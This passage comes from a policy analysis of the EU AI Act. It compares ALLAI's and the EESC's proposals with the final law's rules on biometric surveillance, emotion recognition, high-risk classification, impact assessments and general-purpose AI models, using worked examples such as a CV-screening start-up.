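Governments wanted the police to keep live identification for serious cases. The Council's December 2022 position allowed it in public spaces when strictly necessary, as Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* reports. If someone abducts a child, officers cannot watch every station camera, but software can compare each passing face with the child's photograph. An absolute ban would stop the police from using that software even in such a case. Supporters of exceptions could add that a short list of purposes and a judge's approval protect everyone else.

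The EDPB and EDPS replied that such a system must process the data of everyone who passes in order to find a few people. They also expected there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running it continuously. Errors add to the problem. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people, perhaps to find a single suspect. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Protect workers, support small businesses and safeguard fundamental rights in AI legislation* describes a November 2021 conference where speakers argued that the risk of false results outweighed the benefits of facial recognition in public spaces.

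An officer can check a match before acting on it, and many people would accept 100 brief mistaken stops to save an abducted child. The governments' case is strong for that exception and for the one covering imminent attacks. It is weaker for the exception police could use most often, the search for suspects of past crimes, because these suspects may pose no immediate danger and police can often find them by other means.

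Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023. The deal reached in December departed from that position, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

### What the law adopted

*Article 5* of the final law contains four biometric prohibitions, and three of them bind companies and public authorities alike.

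Point (e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras. Point (f) bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Point (g) bans using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This last ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and it makes some allowance for law enforcement.

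Point (h) keeps the draft's ban on live remote identification by the police, with its five conditions and three exceptions, but lawmakers tightened the exceptions somewhat. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* allows a search for a suspect only if the offence is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

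Recital 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) repeats the draft's rule that police cannot avoid the ban by building in a minor delay. But the ban in point (h) does not apply at border checkpoints or in prisons, because they do not count as publicly accessible spaces.

Searches of recorded footage remain legal, under rules that the draft did not contain. Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, and they may not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. These rules are looser than those for live identification, because they apply to any criminal offence, however minor, and the administrative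 authority that gives approval need not be independent, although a court must be able to review its decision.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is high-risk but legal. Anyone using it must tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime. Parliament also wanted to ban it in policing and border control. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, much as ALLAI did, and justifies the narrower ban by the power that employers and schools have over people. That reasoning applies at least as well to a border guard questioning an asylum seeker. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* mentions iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project for interrogating migrants that planned pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

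The 2026 amendment did not change these biometric prohibitions. The European Parliament and Council used it to add bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. But the high-risk duties were postponed to December 2027, which also delays the rules on searching recorded footage. Recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains the postponement. A police force that installs its search software before then may have until August 2030 to comply, under the transitional rule for public authorities. Until the new rules apply, data-protection law and national law govern such searches.

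### Three cases

| Case | Commission draft, 2021 | ALLAI's proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police search stored video for a face | Legal, high-risk | Banned unless an exception applies | Legal, high-risk; authorisation sometimes needed |
| Employer reads applicants' emotions | Legal, high-risk | Banned | Banned |
| Shop sorts customers by age | Legal; customers must be told | Banned unless an exception applies | Legal; customers must be told |

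Suppose a man throws a brick through a shop window during a demonstration. The next day, the police take his face from a security video and search for it in their photo database. The draft allowed this because the search was not live. ALLAI's general ban would have covered it, and Muller's brief does not specify whether ordinary criminal investigations would qualify for an exception.

Under the final law, the police do not need authorisation for this search, because Article 26(10) exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. They would need it if they then used the man's face to trace his movements through a week of the city's recordings. They could not run every demonstrator's face through the database only to find out who had attended. The law therefore protects the peaceful demonstrators Muller was worried about, if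 the police respect this limit. But a "genuine and foreseeable threat" of a crime is enough to establish the necessary link, and police might claim such a threat at many demonstrations.

In the second case, an employer records video interviews, and software scores each applicant's enthusiasm from face and voice. The draft treated the software as a high-risk recruitment tool. ALLAI wanted it banned, and point (f) bans it, although there was some doubt about whether the ban covers applicants, who do not yet work for the employer. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 remove most of that doubt by including recruitment, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

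The employer might still be able to use a similar product legally. The ban does not cover software that infers enthusiasm from written answers, because text is not biometric data. It also appears not to cover software that rates "leadership" or "conscientiousness" from a face, since these are personality traits rather than emotions. Recital 16 treats sorting people by personality as biometric categorisation, but point (g) does not list personality among the categories it forbids. Both products would remain high-risk recruitment tools. ALLAI's category of assessment included traits as well as emotions, so its ban would have covered the second product, for which the scientific evidence is no better.

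The third case is Muller's advertising display in a shop, which shows toys to teenagers and garden furniture to pensioners. It is legal under the final law because point (g) does not list age. It is probably not high-risk either. Annex III covers categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics, and the preamble ties this to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which does not include age. The shop must tell customers that the system is operating.

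The display's operator cannot avoid its duty under the Act by arguing that the display does not identify people by name. Kindt (2025) notes in *EU biometric data regulation* that the Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify someone.

A general ban looks least convincing here. Guessing a customer's age to choose an advert is irritating and slightly creepy, but it does much less harm than identifying demonstrators. The same technology could stop a self-service checkout from selling beer to a child. ALLAI would have needed an exception for that, because estimating age does not verify identity. Lawmakers who start from a general ban must foresee every harmless use in order to exempt it, and a short list of banned uses has the same problem with harmful ones.

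### Reception and enforcement

Digital-rights groups were dissatisfied throughout. EDRi, a European network of such groups, wrote in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* that the draft ban had so many caveats that it could "scarcely be called a prohibition". In *Remote biometric identification* (2023), it accused the Council of weakening the ban further. After the December 2023 deal, Amnesty International said that the failure to ban public mass surveillance set a devastating global precedent. These groups judged the law mainly by point (h), where they did not get the ban they wanted. But the law contains prohibitions on emotion recognition at work and on the scraping of faces that the draft lacked.

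The Commission's guidelines clarify how the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace applies. According to CMS, a call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but the ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions. An employer that analyses recorded calls must therefore separate employees' voices from customers'. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a haulage company may use a camera that warns a sleepy driver.

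Little enforcement has tested these interpretations. No fine for a biometric practice under Article 5 has come to light, although regulators have been able to impose them since August 2025. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, a post on Dostupný advokát's Czech legal-services blog, describes what it calls the first decision on biometric identification under the Act. The authority reportedly considered whether the place was publicly accessible, among other things, as well as whether the technology worked. The Act requires that kind of scrutiny, but one decision reported by a commercial blog is little evidence of how courts across the EU will treat police requests.

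## High-risk AI, fundamental-rights safeguards and general-purpose AI

The AI Act allows most of the uses ALLAI failed to get banned, such as hiring software and emotion recognition at borders, but classifies them as high-risk. How well the law protects people from them depends on which systems count as high-risk and what companies must do about those systems. ALLAI wanted to change both, but it also objected to the way the law sorts AI by risk.

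### The objection to sorting by risk

The EESC's 2021 opinion warned that listing criticised practices as permitted uses could "normalise and mainstream" them, as the EESC's press release put it. One of the opinion's examples was exam software that tracks students' eye movements and keystrokes. A university that finds such software in Annex III might conclude that the EU approves of it as long as the supplier completes the required paperwork.

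Lawmakers partly answered this concern. Recital 63 of the final Act states that a high-risk classification does not make a system's use lawful under other laws. In Annex III, the headings for biometrics, policing and migration now cover AI only "in so far as" other law permits its use, but the headings for education and employment lack this wording (Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* sets out the annex in full).

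The European Economic and Social Committee also doubted that meeting the requirements would always reduce the harm, particularly to less prominent rights such as the presumption of innocence and the right to strike. For example, software that predicts which warehouse workers will organise a strike would become more dangerous to them with better data and more accurate predictions. The final Article 9, reproduced in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, does little about such cases, because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Like the draft, the final law lets authorities act against a system that meets every requirement and still endangers people's rights, but they would normally do so after the damage had begun.

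In its paper on classification, ALLAI argued that the draft classified AI by a limited set of criteria, which gave some considerations priority and excluded others, contrary to fundamental-rights doctrine. A court deciding whether a measure violates someone's rights asks whether it has a legitimate aim, whether something milder would work and whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. The answer depends on circumstances that lawmakers cannot know when they write a list.

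But courts often rule years after the event, and a small company needs to know its duties before it builds a product. Gasiola (2025) points out that uncertainty about risk levels or the criteria for them can lead companies to comply wrongly, so that the regulator also misses its goal. A list also keeps costs proportionate, because testing, documenting and monitoring a system is expensive, and few people would benefit if every maker of a spam filter had to do it. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya accordingly limits the high-risk category to systems with a significant harmful impact.

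The list also leaves courts free to weigh the circumstances later, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still applies. ALLAI's objection is therefore a good reason to require a separate assessment of each use before it starts, but it only weakly supports abolishing the list.

### What the list covers

| Request from ALLAI or the EESC | Final Annex III and Article 7 |
|---|---|
| Telecom and internet infrastructure | Added, but only for safety components |
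| Financial infrastructure; air, rail and water traffic management | Not added |
| Personalised education | Partly covered, where AI evaluates learning and the results steer it |
| Essential private services, such as housing and telecom | Credit scoring, plus life and health insurance |
| Elections | Added for AI meant to influence votes, but not for content moderation |
| Power to add new areas | Not granted |

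The EESC did not want the infrastructure entry restricted to safety components, and the 2026 amendment moved the law further from that position. Under the new Article 6(1a), in the text published by the European Parliament and Council, AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A telecom company's software for routing calls cheaply is therefore probably not high-risk, unless a fault could cut off emergency calls.

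The entry on private services leaves a similar gap in housing. A landlord's software is high-risk if it rates applicants' creditworthiness, but probably not if it predicts which tenants will complain about repairs, even though its prediction may determine who gets a flat.

ALLAI's request on elections was more successful. The EESC had regretted that the draft left out elections, and the final high-risk list has an entry for them. The entry does not cover the systems platforms use to decide which political posts to remove, because their purpose is not to influence the vote.

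Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. ALLAI had warned that this would make the law less future-proof. Cabral agrees that AI in a new area could stay outside the Act for a long time, even if its dangers were obvious. He would have providers assess the risk of their own systems, with the uses now in Annex III presumed to be high-risk. He thinks this would also benefit businesses, because a flexible test would need fewer amendments than a closed list.

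Cabral acknowledges the objection that this would give providers more power, and replies that the presumption would preserve today's protection. But the presumption would not help in a new area, where the first judge would be a company with good reason to answer "not high-risk". Letting the Commission add areas would avoid that problem, but the EU treaties allow it to amend only non-essential elements of a law, and the areas a law regulates are arguably essential. For now, the Commission must report by August 2028, and every four years thereafter, on whether Parliament and the Council should add areas.

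### The exemption for listed systems

The 2021 draft classified any system whose use was listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council's general approach added a condition that excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. In its analysis of that position, ALLAI warned that this "extra horizontal layer" would weaken the law.

The layer survived in a different form. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. This can be the case when it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its guide *High-risk AI systems* that the exemption never applies to a system that profiles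 people.

A start-up might license a large language model and build it into a tool for screening CVs. If the tool scores each applicant out of 100, it profiles people and is always high-risk. If it only converts CVs to a common format, the start-up can probably claim the exemption. A tool that condenses each CV into five lines is harder to classify. The start-up could call this preparation, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries won't see what the model left out.

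The start-up itself decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons, but an authority might not check them until much later. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warns in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that classification without further guidance could create loopholes. According to Riehle's summary, the agency fears that a broad reading of the exemptions could let police systems with substantial effects on people's rights avoid the stricter rules.

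ALLAI's warning was therefore reasonable, but the rule on profiling makes it much less applicable to software used to assess individuals. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but the Commission did not release its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation until May.

### Impact assessments, explanations and complaints

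To address the list's rigidity, ALLAI proposed a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written examination of how a system may affect people's rights. In its first in-depth paper, ALLAI called for an assessment of every high-risk system, while the draft required none.

Article 27 now requires some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A small town that uses an AI tool to screen CVs must therefore carry out an assessment, while a supermarket chain that screens 50,000 applicants a year with the same tool need not. Deployers must describe the people affected, the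 likely harms and their plans for dealing with them, and send the results to the authorities. Article 27 does not require them to abandon a system if the results are bad.

The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to their existing data-protection assessments instead of repeating them. This saves work, but an employer could reuse an assessment that focuses on data security and barely considers discrimination.

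ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b*, its paper on the requirements for high-risk AI, also asked for a right to an explanation for "affectees", the people a system affects. Article 86 grants a similar right. A rejected applicant can ask the employer about the CV tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the rejection significantly affects them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. But Article 13 obliges providers to supply information for explaining a system's output only "where applicable", so an employer might know that the tool gave an applicant 41 points without being able to find out why.

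The EESC requested a complaints and redress procedure for people and organisations harmed by AI. Article 85 is broader in that anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, even if they were not harmed. But it provides no compensation, and the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue, but later withdrew it.

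### Who checks the system

ALLAI and the EESC wanted independent assessors to examine all high-risk AI. The EESC feared that if providers assessed themselves, they would reduce complex duties to a checklist of yes-or-no answers.

Lawmakers largely kept the draft's system for assessing compliance. Under Article 43, the provider of the CV tool checks its own compliance, as do providers in every other Annex III area except biometrics. A biometrics provider can often avoid an outside assessment by following official technical standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the existing checks for those products.

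The main argument for self-assessment is that few organisations knew how to certify hiring or policing software, so requiring their approval could have kept useful products off the market for years. Later delays support this argument. According to the recitals of the EU's 2026 amendment, national arrangements for assessing conformity were late even for the limited outside checks in the Act. But Riehle reports that the Agency for Fundamental Rights found self-assessments are often insufficient, partly because companies lack the knowledge to do them well. Lawmakers could have phased in outside checks, starting with policing and migration, where the people affected have little chance to complain.

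The EESC also wanted employees who oversee AI systems to be protected from demotion or dismissal if they overrule the system. The Act requires deployers to give these employees training, authority and support, but it does not protect their jobs. A recruiter who repeatedly rejects the candidates an AI tool recommends, for example, has to rely on ordinary employment law for protection.

### Sensitive data and the missing requirements

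ALLAI asked for the deletion of Article 10(5) of the draft, which allowed providers of high-risk AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Deleting it could have weakened protection against discrimination.

A file of job applicants' ethnic origins is dangerous if somebody leaks it or uses it for another purpose. But a start-up can hardly discover that its hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants of Turkish origin if it does not know who they are. It could test the tool with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, though this may miss subtler patterns among real applicants. Lawmakers kept the permission to use such data, but only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

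The 2026 amendment deleted Article 10(5) but moved its permission to a new Article 4a and extended it. Under the text from the European Parliament and Council, employers and other deployers can now use sensitive data in this way, as can providers of AI that is not high-risk, all subject to the same safeguards. The law is now further from ALLAI's position than the draft was, though it probably makes discrimination easier to uncover.

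ALLAI also listed six principles from the Ethics Guidelines that it considered missing from the requirements: human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, environmental well-being and societal well-being. None became a separate requirement. Article 10 provides some protection against discrimination by requiring providers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take measures against them. The Act addresses explainability mainly in Article 86. It relies on data-protection law for privacy and, for most AI systems, leaves environmental goals to voluntary codes. Human autonomy received the least protection, since no requirement addresses whether a person should make the decision instead of an AI system.

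Few of these safeguards are in effect yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI in employment. The CV tool's provider therefore has until 2 December 2027 to meet the requirements, and deployers do not have to carry out an impact assessment before then. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 either, because it depends on the same classification.

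### General-purpose AI

The start-up's CV tool uses a language model that someone else built. The start-up cannot inspect all the text the model was trained on, and the model's provider may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring. The 2021 draft classified systems by their intended purpose, which works badly for a model with thousands of possible purposes.

ALLAI proposed using "reasonably foreseeable use", an idea from product-safety law. Muller (2023) argued in *General Purpose AI* that if a provider can reasonably foresee a high-risk use of its system, the system should count as high-risk, whatever the provider says it is for. She thought such systems should meet a higher standard because they can fail in many places at once. If 20 employers use the same model and it undervalues career breaks, a mother returning to work may get 20 rejections. Weaker rules for the model's provider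 would also leave a start-up building on the model responsible for all the requirements, but dependent on the provider's help to meet them.

The Council had taken up part of this idea. Its general approach covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk AI, but left the Commission to adapt the requirements later. Muller saw little need for adaptation. She checked which existing requirements a provider could meet without knowing how customers would use its system.

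| Requirement | Muller's finding |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Reasonable for the provider |
| Data (Article 10) | General quality rules are easy to meet; rules about particular groups only for known or foreseeable uses |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Reasonable, and useful to customers |
| Logging (Article 12) | Customers cannot comply unless the provider builds it in |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Provider can meet almost all of it |
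| Human oversight (Article 14) | Technical measures probably have to be built into the core system |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Possible, if judged by foreseeable use |

Muller found two exceptions. A provider cannot describe the oversight measures that its customers must take, and it cannot ensure that two people check each match, as the rules for remote biometric identification require. She did not examine whether the requirements were technically achievable for anyone. In her view, a system that could not meet them would fail to comply.

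The check is most convincing on data and documentation, because only the model's provider knows how it trained the model. It is less convincing on logging and oversight, because the start-up can record every CV it sends and every score it receives, and can add a button that lets recruiters overrule the score. Accuracy is also hard to assign to the provider alone, since the scores depend heavily on the start-up's instructions to the model.

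The larger problem is that a foreseeability test would not separate risky models from harmless ones, because almost every use in Annex III is foreseeable for a capable language model. Muller accepted that general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even for low-risk uses, and thought this would raise their quality. But a company offering a small model for drafting emails would then have to prepare for its use in policing, asylum and hiring. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one, which would work against ALLAI's aim of limiting the concentration of power.

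By May 2023, Muller also supported separate rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build. In her evidence to the German parliament, *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), she repeated the argument from foreseeable use but welcomed the European Parliament's proposed Article 28b. It would have required all foundation model providers to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data for bias, inform customers and register their models. Providers of models for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

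Lawmakers chose a separate regime, in Articles 51 to 55, that is lighter than Article 28b for most models. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

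These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them as it did the high-risk rules. But they depend mainly on a model's capabilities, while ALLAI wanted them to depend on its likely uses. A less capable model may escape Article 55 even if it screens half of Europe's job applicants. Providers that are covered will concentrate on other dangers, because the code of practice for these models focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The rules for general-purpose models do not specifically require anyone to test whether a model ranks women's CVs lower than men's. The start-up has to do that, as the provider of the high-risk tool.

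Article 25 requires the start-up and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to this rule. The rule exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models, so it partly addresses the dependence that Muller described.

The Act still differs sharply from her proposal when an employer uses a chatbot directly, with no start-up in between. If a personnel manager pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate by sharing documentation and known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. One sentence in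 the terms of use may therefore be enough to escape this duty. That would not be enough under ALLAI's test, because a provider can foresee that some employers will ignore the sentence.
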